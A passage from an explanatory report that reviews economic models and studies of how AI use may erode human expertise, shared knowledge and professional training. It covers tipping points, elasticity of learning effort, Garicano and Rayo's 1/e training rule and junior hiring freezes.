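The usual argument for a threshold is that beginners need experts to teach them. Caosun and Aral warn that apprenticeships and residency programmes depend on experienced practitioners, and that if those practitioners lose their skill, too few will be left to train the next generation. But a need for teachers gives only γ = 1. If half the teachers leave and each remaining teacher trains as many juniors as before, the profession shrinks but can still renew itself.

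For γ to exceed 1, each remaining expert must become worse at producing successors as colleagues disappear. Battu suggests this might happen because training combines several ingredients, such as mentors, established routines and institutional memory. If a junior needs both a mentor and a team that still does the work by hand, and each becomes half as common, about a quarter as many juniors will find both. Fixed requirements could have the same effect, since a professional exam needs examiners however few people sit it.

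Economists have used this assumption for decades. In *Threshold Externalities in Economic Development*, Azariadis and Drazen (1990) set out to explain why countries with access to similar technology need not converge on the same growth path. In their model, increasing social returns to accumulating skill let an economy settle in more than one stable state. The model is a respectable precedent for assuming that γ is above 1, but it provides little evidence about whether that holds for radiologists.

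There is good evidence that people learn from their colleagues. Jarosch, Oberfield and Rossi-Hansberg (2021), in *Learning from Coworkers*, followed German workers in 1999–2009 and compared people with the same pay, age, education and occupation. A worker whose colleagues in the same workplace and occupation earned twice as much as another's could expect to earn nearly 7% more the next year and 21% more after ten years. Better-paid colleagues had three to five times as much influence as worse-paid ones, which fits the idea that people learn mainly from those who know more. But the evidence doesn't settle whether γ is above 1, because it concerns the quality of a worker's team, not the number of experts in a profession. Colleagues could also affect learning even if γ is 1 or less.

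Estimates of how individuals build skill don't settle it either. In *The Human Capital Production Function*, Gao, Keane and colleagues found that the returns to practice diminish as a person works more hours. That finding describes *s* for one person, whereas γ describes how training depends on everyone else's skill. They also showed that the parameters of the standard formula for skill formation are hard to estimate, because many combinations fit the data almost equally well. Even with better data on teachers and trainees, γ could be difficult to estimate reliably.

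The best argument against increasing returns is that people can learn without experts nearby. Textbooks and recordings remain available after experts retire, and an AI tutor can teach a million students as easily as ten. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes firms that write down expertise once and copy it at scale. They would train juniors on selected difficult cases and records of past failures, and rotate them through supervised work checking AI output. Firms would still need a supply of supervisors, but a few could train many juniors.

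Even weak sources of this kind would remove the threshold. If Battu's equation includes some learning that works equally well however few experts remain, and that learning is just 4% as strong as learning in a profession at full strength, there is no tipping point at any level of practice. The decline is still steep, with the stock settling at 0.62 if 40% of institutions hold back and at 0.18 if 30% do. But it has no jump, and it reverses when institutions resume practice.

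Much therefore depends on whether anyone can reach basic competence from materials alone. Many people clearly can in widely documented skills, such as programming in a popular language, but it is doubtful for other skills. Catrinescu argues that AI vendors will be able to capture much practical know-how from their many customers, but not what is specific to one firm, such as its old systems, its regulator's habits and the reasons for decisions made years ago. Materials also go out of date. A library of failures by today's AI may be a poor guide to the mistakes of later systems, so people who can recognise the new mistakes have to add them.

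### When AI adds to practice

In the model so far, AI has only reduced practice. Battu also allows for AI that increases it, for example by proposing rival explanations that people have to test, or by asking for the user's own diagnosis before revealing an answer. If AI raised practice from 0.85 to 0.95, the stock would rise from 0.95 to 0.99 and the minimum viable stock would fall from about 0.05 to 0.01. More AI would then make a collapse less likely, so limiting its use would be counterproductive.

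Calculators are an encouraging precedent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which students who used calculators got better at both calculation and problem-solving. But students using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, and a chatbot can do that for them too.

How much people learn while using AI appears to depend heavily on the tool's design. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, point to experiments in which people made decisions with AI help. When the AI gave explanations and left the decision to them, they learned. When it gave recommendations, their immediate decisions improved, but they did not learn as much. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a study in which delegating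 whole tasks to AI reduced students' understanding but some other ways of using it did not, the same pattern as among Shen and Tamkin's programmers.

The mathematics tutor that gave hints only preserved practice. Students did no worse in the later exam, which in the model means that practice stayed at 0.85. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided scores, which is closer to adding practice. Either effect would be enough to avoid the tipping point in the model, provided that people used such tools in that way at work, where asking for the answer is often quickest.

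The same tool can also have opposite effects on different people. Battu notes that an answer that helps an expert search more widely may replace routines a novice is still developing. A hospital's senior doctors could then improve with AI while its training of junior doctors failed, and the problem would not show up in average performance for years.

### Thresholds that come from the decision to use AI

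In Battu's main results, AI use doesn't depend on people's skill. In practice, people who lose skill have more reason to rely on AI, which erodes their skill further. They may also put less effort into learning. This feedback can create a threshold even without increasing returns in training.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a single learner with and without a threshold. If the learner hands a fixed share of tasks to AI, skill always settles at a single level, which falls smoothly as that share rises. With the paper's standard settings, that level is 0.54 when the learner delegates 30% of tasks and 0.33 at 50%. If the learner instead delegates more whenever AI does better, the learner ends up either with full skill and no delegation or with no skill and full delegation. Small differences at the start can determine which. Beginners are especially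 vulnerable, because even modest delegation can put them on the path to dependence. More capable AI widens the range of starting points that lead to dependence and prolongs the period in which delegation seems beneficial.

That result concerns individuals, and individual thresholds need not produce a threshold for society. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a whole population. Each person's skill grows with practice at a rate that doesn't depend on anyone else's skill, which in Battu's terms is γ = 0. If the share of people using AI were fixed, average skill would settle at the share working without it, so skill would fall in proportion to AI use, with no threshold. But people in the model tend to copy colleagues who do better, and this imitation is enough to produce two stable outcomes.

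Suppose the work of a full expert is worth 1. A population of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. In Lambiotte's standard case, a population that depends on AI gives it up only if that value falls below 0.32. The value has to fall that far because people who stop using AI start with almost no skill, so colleagues see little to copy, and most go back to AI before relearning much. At any value from 0.32 to 1, a population remains expert or dependent on AI, whichever it already is.

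The speed of relearning determines how far the value of AI-assisted work must fall before people return. If they relearned twice as fast, they would return at 0.49 instead of 0.32. The speed of forgetting doesn't change this value, but it affects how easily a population tips into dependence. When AI-assisted work is worth 0.6 and a population's skills have adjusted to its habits, a population that forgets slowly tips once 71% of people use AI. If it forgets four times as fast, it tips at 48%. Retraining people who want to return would therefore help them do so before the value of AI-assisted work falls as far, while designing AI that keeps its users engaged would slow forgetting and make the population harder to tip.

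A temporary advantage can be enough to keep a population dependent on AI after the advantage ends. Lambiotte also simulated a period of cheap AI that temporarily raised its value from 0.6 to 1.2. When the period lasted 15 units of time, the population went back to working without AI in every run, and when it lasted 17 units, the population stayed dependent in every run. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months. These figures are also uncalibrated, and they describe changes in individual habits, not the renewal of a profession over decades.

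Frigerio and colleagues study a similar model and find that the results depend heavily on whether skill is pooled. If everyone who works unaided has the average skill of the whole population, two outcomes are possible whenever the basic value of AI is between 0.33 and 0.92 times that of an expert's work. If each person has their own skill, and it adapts about as fast as people change their habits, the range shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.96. If skill adapts nearly three times as fast as habits change, the range disappears. People who keep practising keep their skill, whatever others do, so working without AI remains worthwhile. But the population becomes divided, with some people highly skilled and others dependent on AI.

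Random variation between people also affects whether a model shows a sharp drop. In *The enrichment paradox*, the high-skill state disappears smoothly in the equations for the average, and a sharp drop appears only in the simulation of individuals.

Imitation and shared training call for different kinds of restraint. A hospital can stop imitating others by requiring juniors to read scans unaided, but that rule can't replace the courses and examiners that many hospitals sustain together.

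## When reliance on AI erodes shared knowledge

A threshold can also come from people's reasons for learning. Most people study a problem because they need to solve it, and what they learn adds to shared knowledge. If AI solves the problem for them, they have less reason to study, and shared knowledge may decline even where teachers and courses are plentiful. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this process mathematically. As in Battu's model, whether there is a threshold depends on one number, but here the number describes motivation.

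### Learning for private reasons

The three MIT researchers distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. General knowledge is useful to everyone, while context-specific knowledge concerns a single case. Good decisions need both, and people often acquire both at once. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets her own system running again, and if she explains the fix online, many other developers benefit. She gains very little from helping them, so her effort depends mostly on her need to fix her own bug. The AI in the model gives advice about the particular case, which is the knowledge she was working to get.

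The model measures general knowledge by how precisely people can estimate something that keeps changing, such as the best treatment for an evolving disease. If the stock of general knowledge is *K* in one period, the next period's stock, *K*′, is given by

1/*K*′ = 1/(*K* + *ne*) + *d*

Here *e* is the effort each person puts into learning, *n* combines the number of people who pool their knowledge with how much their effort reveals, and *d* is how much the world changes between periods. Suppose *K* is 0.8, learning adds 3.2 and *d* is 1. Then 1/*K*′ is 1/4 + 1, or 1.25, so the stock stays at 0.8. If everyone stopped learning, it would fall to 0.44 after one period and 0.31 after two, because old knowledge goes out of date.

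People keep learning until a little more effort costs them as much as it brings:

*e*^(1/ε) = *P*(*K*) × *R*(*A*, *e*)

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. *P* is the chance that a person's general understanding is good enough to use, and it rises with *K*. *R* is the improvement that further effort brings to their understanding of their own case, and it falls as the AI's accuracy, *A*, rises. For example, a doctor who knows more about disease gains more from studying a patient's symptoms, but gains less if the AI gives good advice about that patient.

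ε (epsilon) is the *elasticity of effort*, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. If the reward halves, people with an elasticity of 2 cut their effort to a quarter, and people with an elasticity of 4 cut it to a sixteenth.

*K* measures what a community knows, so it differs from the expertise stock, which is the number of people who can do the work unaided. Effort is closer than *K* to oversight capacity, because people who no longer study cases themselves will struggle to check how AI handles them.

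### Why the dividing line is 4

When *K* falls, learning becomes less rewarding, so people learn less and *K* falls further. Whether this spiral continues depends on the elasticity of effort. If *K* is already small and drops to a quarter of its level, *P* halves, because *P* varies with the square root of *K* when *K* is small. The effort needed to keep *K* steady falls to a sixteenth, since there is less knowledge to go out of date. With an elasticity of 3, people cut their effort to an eighth, which is still more than the sixteenth needed, so *K* recovers. With an elasticity of 5, they cut it to a thirty-second, and *K* keeps falling.

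So when the elasticity is below 4, the stock always settles at a single positive level, which declines smoothly as AI becomes more accurate. Above 4, there can be two stable outcomes, plenty of general knowledge or none, separated by a minimum viable stock. As AI becomes more accurate, the higher outcome and the minimum meet at a tipping point, as they do in Battu's model. Past that point, general knowledge always collapses, however much the community started with. This is another case of increasing returns, but here they come from people's incentives rather than a need for colleagues and teachers.

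Just before the tipping point, more accurate AI can even leave people knowing less about their own cases, because they study less and the AI's extra accuracy doesn't make up for the knowledge they lose.

The dividing line of 4 depends on the details of the model. If the reward for learning were proportional to *K* when *K* is small, rather than to its square root, the line would be 2. The paper also considers people who can partly separate learning about their own case from adding to general knowledge. The line would rise to 8 if halving their effort reduced their contribution to general knowledge by only 29%, and fall to 2 if it reduced that contribution by 75%.

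### Decline without a tipping point

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even with an elasticity below 4, general knowledge and welfare tend to zero as AI accuracy grows without limit, because the reward for learning also tends to zero.

The paper gives no numerical example, but its equations can be solved for a simple case. Suppose the elasticity is 2, the largest possible stock is 1, and the stock settles at 0.80 without AI. Suppose each person's effort adds little to what they know about their own case. An AI accuracy of 1 means AI tells people as much about their case as they would know without any effort.

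| AI accuracy | General knowledge | Chance that a decision is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 11% |

Moderately accurate AI helps slightly, because better advice outweighs the loss of general knowledge. At an accuracy of 4, people understand their own case correctly 97% of the time but make the right decision only 11% of the time, because they no longer have the general knowledge needed to act on it. The decline in knowledge is continuous and has no hysteresis, so making AI less accurate would eventually restore it, but a society that kept improving its AI would still lose nearly all of it.

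With an elasticity of 6 and the same starting point of 0.80, the tipping point comes at an AI accuracy of only 0.13. The stock has shrunk to about 0.4 at that point, and any further improvement in AI eventually reduces it to zero.

An elasticity just below 4 could be almost as bad as one above 4. Once *K* is small, an improvement in AI that halves *R* eventually reduces *K* to 63% of its previous level if the elasticity is 1, to 25% if it is 2, and to about 1.6% if it is 3.

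Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the paper, suggests that AI erodes knowledge without eliminating it where learning is "sticky", as in professions with mandatory training. This is true at any given level of AI accuracy, but it remains true however accurate AI becomes only if the training guarantees a minimum of real effort. A course that students can pass by handing in an AI's answers would not guarantee that effort.

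### If some people do without AI advice

Everyone in the paper's model receives AI advice of the same quality. To study restraint, suppose instead that a share *x* of people do not use AI, a case the paper does not consider. Both groups draw on the same general knowledge and add to it. As AI becomes more accurate, its users' effort falls toward zero, leaving only the non-users to replenish that knowledge. The community then behaves like one that is *x* times as large and has no AI.

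The paper's results on community size therefore apply. With an elasticity above 4, a community that is too small cannot sustain its knowledge, so there is a critical share. Any positive share preserves some knowledge if the elasticity is below 4. The next table continues the example, with AI so accurate that its users make no effort.

| Share of people not using AI advice | General knowledge, elasticity 2 | General knowledge, elasticity 6 |
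|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 40% | 0.63 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0 |

The critical share at an elasticity of 6 is about 46%. It would be 23% in a community twice as large, because knowledge survives if enough people keep learning, whatever their share of the community. A profession that shares what it learns across many countries could therefore preserve its knowledge with a smaller share of learners than one that doesn't.

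Below an elasticity of 4, the value of partial restraint depends on the elasticity. When few people hold back, the stock of shared knowledge is roughly proportional to their number if the elasticity is 2, but if it is 3, a tenfold drop in their number eventually cuts the stock about a hundredfold.

Restraint also puts those who practise it at a disadvantage. With an elasticity of 2 and half the population holding back, AI users make the right decision 59% of the time and the others 40%. The average is about 49%, compared with 45% when everyone uses AI of the best accuracy. But each person who holds back would do better by switching to AI, so this arrangement would probably not last without rules or rewards.

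These figures are also based on the assumption that AI users and non-users are equally skilled. In Lambiotte's model, two populations with the same AI use and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on how skill is divided between users and non-users. A critical share could therefore be higher if the non-users were mostly beginners.

### Limiting the accuracy of AI

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could preserve people's reasons to learn by adding random noise to AI recommendations. For the case with two stable outcomes, they propose a two-phase policy. The regulator first suppresses AI advice completely, so that people learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers. It then allows AI again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that is best for long-run welfare.

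The moratorium has to last until knowledge exceeds the minimum viable stock under the cap that follows. It works only if knowledge is still above the lower minimum that applies without AI. Below that level, even a permanent ban would not restore knowledge. The Stone Center summary calls a two-phase policy necessary "in general", but according to the paper, a community that still has plenty of knowledge can skip the moratorium.

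The case for this policy has two weaknesses even within the model. First, it ranks policies by average welfare over an endless future, so welfare lost during a moratorium doesn't affect the ranking, even if the moratorium lasts a century. Second, the best cap leaves little room for error. In very large communities, the best accuracy approaches a fixed fraction of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses, and that fraction is at least 80% when the elasticity is above 4. With an elasticity of 5, AI that was 20% more accurate than the regulator intended would reach the point of collapse.

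Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, argue that a cap is politically unrealistic because developers have no incentive to make their products worse and countries that lead in AI have little interest in an agreement to limit it. They concede that a cap might work in individual professions, some of which already restrict how people may give advice. They would rather improve the pooling of human knowledge through open repositories, professional bodies and universities, which a country can do without waiting for others.

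Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better pooling of knowledge always raises welfare but only slightly raises the level of AI accuracy a community can tolerate. In large communities, each tenfold increase in the number of people pooling their knowledge raises this tipping point by about the same amount. If AI accuracy keeps growing, it will soon pass the higher tipping point.

AI might help people pool their knowledge, for instance by finding and combining what they have written. The paper shows that knowledge still tends to zero unless this effect grows exponentially with AI accuracy, at a high enough rate. With an elasticity of 2, each increase of 1 in accuracy, on the scale of the first table, would have to multiply the effective size of the community by at least 2.7.

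### Which assumptions matter

The people in the model are identical and live for one period, so they all cut back on learning together when it becomes less rewarding. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities include older experts who have other reasons to maintain knowledge, such as their apprentices or reputation. She compares them to grandmothers, whose help with raising children is one explanation anthropologists have given for why humans live so long. If even a few such experts kept contributing when novices had almost stopped learning, zero knowledge would no longer be a stable outcome.

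The mathematics supports her. In the example with an elasticity of 6, a steady source of knowledge removes the tipping point even if it could sustain a stock of only 0.11 by itself. But the source has to be independent of novices' effort, and older experts meet that condition only for a while, because they gained their knowledge by studying cases when they were young. If novices stop learning now, there will be few older experts in 40 years. Experts who pass on what they learned as novices have much the same effect as a larger community, which lowers the minimum viable stock but does not eliminate it.

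Robbins also proposes senior posts in fields such as medicine and law for people who audit and correct AI output. This could do more, because it would give young people a reason to learn even when AI gives them good advice about their own cases. The posts would have to require skills that candidates could demonstrate without AI.

The model also assumes that context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. That may be true for a doctor who can list a patient's symptoms but doesn't understand the disease, but a patient can benefit from taking the right tablet without understanding it. If advice has some value by itself, people always have some reason to study their own cases, so general knowledge would not vanish at any finite AI accuracy, though it would still tend to zero as accuracy grew. Welfare would not tend to zero, and that could be worse for oversight, because people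 who did well by following advice they didn't understand might never notice that nobody could check it.

In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the paper's most vulnerable assumption and point to AlphaFold, which predicted protein structures for biologists everywhere to use. Recent results in mathematics make the assumption look even weaker. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

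The paper's extension on "synthetic data" covers such discoveries by letting AI add a fixed amount of general knowledge in each period, so the stock cannot fall to zero. In the example, if AI added 1 in each period, the stock would never settle below about 0.62. Discoveries also encourage people to learn, because general knowledge makes studying a case more worthwhile. According to the paper, this should work best where a computer can verify the results, as in games and formal proofs, and less well where checking is slow or expensive. Mathematics is therefore an unusually favourable case, and medicine or law may benefit much less.

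Even in this extension, people's effort tends to zero as AI advice becomes more accurate. General knowledge would survive, but few people would practise the work themselves. For example, a library of correct proofs can keep growing while fewer people are able to find a mistake in the next one. Proof-checking software can do part of this checking in mathematics, but no comparable program can confirm a diagnosis or a legal opinion.

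Kallel and El Louadi also expect AI advice to get worse as human knowledge declines, and treat this as the theory's most distinctive prediction. The paper's equations do not imply it, because they hold AI accuracy fixed. In the equations, the advice loses its value because people can no longer use it. AI that stays accurate for decades would therefore not be evidence against the model. If AI did get worse as knowledge declined, people would have more reason to learn, which would slow the decline.

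### Has anyone measured the elasticity?

Nobody appears to have measured the elasticity that the threshold depends on. Kallel and El Louadi suggest estimating this elasticity by comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times. They expect it to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose licences and reputations depend on their skill, and higher where nobody monitors effort.

However, their proposal defines elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, whereas the dividing line of 4 applies to the response of effort to the reward for learning. In the example with an elasticity of 2, a 1% improvement in AI accuracy reduces effort by about 1.5% when accuracy is 1 and by about 4.8% when accuracy is 4, before any change in general knowledge. Because 4.8 is above the dividing line, a researcher who found it might wrongly conclude that there was a threshold.

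An elasticity above 4 would be very high if people only worked a little less on each problem, but it is more plausible if many stop doing a kind of work altogether. Kallel and El Louadi argue that people stopping altogether would cause most of a collapse, and that this would not show up in a study of average effort per task.

The best evidence that AI reduces contributions to shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. This may not mean that programmers are learning less, since they might be solving just as many problems with AI and no longer discussing them in public.

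Experiments show that people try less hard when AI is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 résumés and gave some recruiters AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. Those with lower-quality AI put in more effort and judged the applications more accurately than those with higher-quality AI. This is worse than Acemoglu and colleagues assume, because in their model people reduce their effort only as far as the advice justifies, so better AI cannot harm today's decisions.

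*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) likewise found that people checking facts online put in less effort when the AI was confident. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated their own accuracy. This overconfidence could keep people learning for longer than the model predicts.

The effects on later effort and learning are mixed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant for some of the problems. When they then had to work alone, those who had used the assistant did worse and were less persistent. If such effects last, a moratorium would restore learning more slowly than in the model, where effort recovers as soon as the advice stops. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues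 conclude in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) that generative AI has reduced both the time students spend on mathematics problems and how much they learn from them.

The model leaves out that people can also redirect their effort. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, attribute part of their students' better test results to spending less time on writing and more on looking for information.

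To estimate the elasticity, researchers would have to vary the reward for learning and measure how much people learn. DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2021) used this approach for ordinary work in *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, varying pay rates to see how output responded. Researchers could similarly pay trainees different amounts for passing tests without AI and record how much they studied over a year or more.

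The model assumes that the elasticity, or how strongly effort responds to the reward for learning, is the same at every level of effort. But whether collapse is a stable outcome depends on how people respond when knowledge and effort are already very low. Doctors in a thriving profession might hardly react to a small fall in the reward for learning, yet give up quickly once most of their colleagues had done so. A study of the thriving profession would not show how they would respond near collapse.

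## When training new professionals stops paying

In many professions, employers recover the cost of training beginners from the routine work those beginners do, and AI is taking over that work first. If training loses money as a result, employers may stop offering it, even to beginners who want to learn.

### How juniors pay for their training

The economist Gary Becker explained that companies hesitate to teach skills that are useful everywhere because a rival can hire the trained person away. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, describes the usual solution. A law firm bills clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review and pays the associate less than the work brings in. By the time the associate is skilled enough to leave, the firm has recovered the cost of training.

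Trainees have long exchanged work for training. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2017) quotes Adam Smith's remark that apprentices who could not give their master money gave time. It also cites a 1992 study of American surgical residents, who averaged 98 hours a week in hospital and spent about 20 of them on menial tasks. Such tasks teach residents little but help cover the cost of their training.

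Fudenberg and Rayo model the bargain between an expert and a trainee who has no savings, cannot borrow and can leave at any time. The trainee would leave once fully taught, so the expert releases knowledge gradually. Suppose the interest rate is 10% and the trainee could already earn $100,000 a year elsewhere. Leaving now is worth $1 million, the present value of earning that income forever. Staying another year without pay is worthwhile only if the trainee can then earn $110,000 a year. The trainee's skill therefore has to grow at the interest rate.

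Longer training gives the expert more years of cheap work, but the trainee has to start with less knowledge and produces less in each of them. If a fully trained person produces *Y* a year, training that lasts *T* years at interest rate *r* is worth

*Y* × *T* × e^(−*rT*)

to the expert in today's money. This is largest when *T* is 1/*r*, or ten years at 10% interest. The trainee then starts out producing 1/e of a full expert's output, about 37%, where e is Euler's number, roughly 2.72. Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, call this the "1/e rule". The expert teaches that first 37% for nothing, and the trainee earns the rest through work.

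### Why the safe ratio is 2.72

AI that can do routine work alone sets a minimum standard for trainees, because an employer gains nothing from a trainee who produces less than the AI. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) compares a fully trained person's output with the AI's. If the person produces at least e (about 2.72) times as much, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI, and its length does not change. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end it.

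The number comes from the 1/e rule. If AI produces less than 37% of what an expert does, a new trainee already outperforms it, and the employer can keep trading knowledge for work. If AI produces more, the employer has to give away extra knowledge before the trainee is useful, which leaves less to trade for work.

The next table applies the formula using a 10% interest rate and an expert who produces $300,000 a year with AI's help. The figures exclude the trainee's living costs and are based on the assumption that trainees become useful once their output matches that of AI alone.

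| Yearly output of AI alone | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the employer, before onboarding costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 3 | 10 years | $1.10 million |
| $150,000 | 2 | 6.9 years | $1.04 million |
| $200,000 | 1.5 | 4.1 years | $0.81 million |
| $250,000 | 1.2 | 1.8 years | $0.46 million |

A ratio above 2.72 guarantees that training is safe, but training can survive a lower one. When the ratio drops from 3 to 2, training gets a third shorter but loses only 6% of its value. Training collapses when its value no longer covers the cost of recruiting and supervising a beginner. If that cost totals $500,000, training stops paying at a ratio of about 1.23. Garicano's *AI and the Future of Talent* (2025) likewise warns that the risk is greatest where onboarding is expensive.

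AI can also raise the ratio by making experts more productive. If AI alone produces $200,000 but an expert working with it produces $600,000, the ratio is back at 3 and training is worth $2.2 million. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (2026), Rayo describes the two effects as being in a race.

The first version of the paper compares the graduate with AI working alone, while the later version compares the graduate with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Suppose AI alone produces $100,000, but a novice who can catch its worst mistakes produces $125,000 with it. An expert who produces $300,000 then has a ratio of 3 by the first definition and 2.4 by the second. Someone who measured only what AI produces alone would conclude that training was guaranteed to be safe, when by the later definition its safety was not guaranteed.

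### From one employer to a whole profession

The ratio compares productivity, so in the terms used earlier it describes a tipping point in an outside condition. It applies to one employer and one trainee, regardless of how many other employers train. If the 100 hospitals had different onboarding costs, they would stop teaching one after another as AI improved, and the 40 where teaching still paid could continue. A critical share arises only if each hospital's costs or benefits depend on what the others do.

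Fixed costs are one way this can happen. Suppose the course and examination for scan readers cost $1 million a year, however many people take them. Each teaching hospital has two trainees and gains $15,000 a year from each before paying toward that cost. With 100 hospitals, the cost is $5,000 per trainee. With 33, it is just over $15,000, so all of them lose money and the course closes. The critical share of hospitals is therefore 34%. If better AI cuts the gain per trainee to $10,000, the critical share rises to 50%, and at $5,000 every hospital has to take part.

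A minimum class size has the same effect, although colleges can often avoid it by merging courses or teaching online.

Poaching can also create a critical share of employers that train. While juniors' work covers the cost of their training, an employer can afford to lose them once they qualify. If AI takes over that work, the employer can recover the cost only from the people who stay. Suppose 100 hospitals each need one new reader a year, and the hospitals that teach train enough for all 100. If 80 hospitals teach, they keep 80% of the people they train, and if 40 teach, they keep 40%. If a hospital must keep at least half of its trainees to break even, teaching loses money once fewer than 50 hospitals do it.

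Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (not Kallel and El Louadi's paper of the same name), argues that organisations are tempted to cut junior posts because each keeps all of the savings, while every organisation that hires from the profession shares the loss of a future expert. Lovett expects less trouble in nursing and the building trades, where novices learn through physical work that AI cannot easily take over. The paper presents the depletion of whole professions as a testable prediction and does not claim to have observed it.

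Teachers can also become too expensive. When an expert spends an hour teaching, the hospital loses an hour of their other work, which becomes more valuable as experts become scarce. A shortage of experts can therefore make it more expensive to train the new ones needed to end it.

### How many successors an expert trains

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. For a profession, the equivalent is the number of successors each expert trains over a career. If each expert trains six juniors and half of them stay in the profession, the number is 3. A profession needs only one successor per expert to maintain its size, so it shrinks once fewer than a third of experts still train juniors.

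Above that level there is a surplus. If the number of posts is fixed, only one of the three successors can take over from the expert, and the others must wait or find different work. Training could stop in half of the posts, cutting the number of successors per expert to 1.5, without affecting headcount. But moderate losses can combine to push the number below one. If training continues in 60% of posts and the proportion of juniors who stay falls from a half to a quarter, the number is 6 × 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.9. Either change alone would have left it at 1.5 or more.

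*Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models the flow of juniors into senior posts, and its equation can be used to estimate a profession's reproduction number from yearly data. The estimate is the number of juniors per senior, multiplied by the share of juniors who qualify and stay each year, and divided by the share of seniors who leave each year. If a profession has one junior per senior, 9% of juniors qualify and stay, and 4% of seniors leave, its reproduction number is 2.25. It could then lose up to about 56% of its junior posts and still replace its seniors.

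A number below 1 means decline, but the decline can be slow. At 0.9, with 30-year generations, a profession takes about 200 years to shrink by half. It starts growing again as soon as the number is back above 1, if some experts remain. This case has a critical share but no minimum viable stock and no hysteresis.

This differs from the earlier result for Battu's model, where a critical share required increasing returns. In that model, institutions that used AI fully still practised enough to sustain a small stock, whereas here the posts that stop training contribute nothing. A loss becomes self-sustaining only if the reproduction number falls as the profession shrinks, for example because courses close or teaching becomes more expensive.

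### Slower growth without a collapse

Entry-level automation could also damage expertise without reducing the number of trainees. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models novices who learn by working beside one expert and become as skilled as that expert. If each expert who teaches takes four novices, the best quarter of experts can teach the whole next generation. If AI does so much of the routine work that each expert needs only two novices, half of the novices learn from the second-best quarter instead.

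Skill still grows, but more slowly than it would without the technology. In a distribution of the kind Ide uses, with one expert in eight at least twice as skilled as the least skilled expert, average skill rises by 59% per generation when each expert teaches four novices and by 26% when each teaches two. Yet output rises as soon as firms adopt the technology, because machines do routine tasks better than novices and the displaced novices allow weaker experts to start producing.

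Automation may also save supervision time, which would let the best experts run larger operations and take on more novices. If this effect is strong enough, skill grows faster than before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the displacement of novices better than it fits this effect. There is not yet direct evidence of where displaced novices go, though press reports suggest that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

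Under these assumptions there is no critical share, and which institutions keep their trainees matters more than how many do. A few hospitals with excellent teachers could preserve more expertise this way than many with mediocre teachers.

The disagreement with Lovett is largely about where juniors go when a good employer no longer needs them. The profession loses quality if they find another employer who teaches, but it loses people, and its reproduction number falls, if they leave the profession. The US payroll figures on young workers suggest that some are leaving occupations exposed to AI or never entering them. However, *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that it is premature to blame AI because remote work spread in the same occupations.

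### Hiring freezes that end and traps that last

Friebel and colleagues show how a severe hiring freeze can be temporary. In their model, AI makes experienced staff more productive, so a firm's current senior staff can do most of the work and it hires few juniors. Too few people then qualify to replace departing seniors, so the firm has to hire many juniors at once. The numbers below are based on the settings of one of their simulations.

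| Period | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 |
| 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 |
| 4 | 28 | 31 |
| Eventually | 29 | 30 |

The firm ends up smaller but with the same ratio of juniors to seniors. If juniors learn very fast, firms never stop alternating between hiring many juniors and hiring none. Friebel and colleagues call the people who reach the job market during a hiring freeze a "lost cohort".

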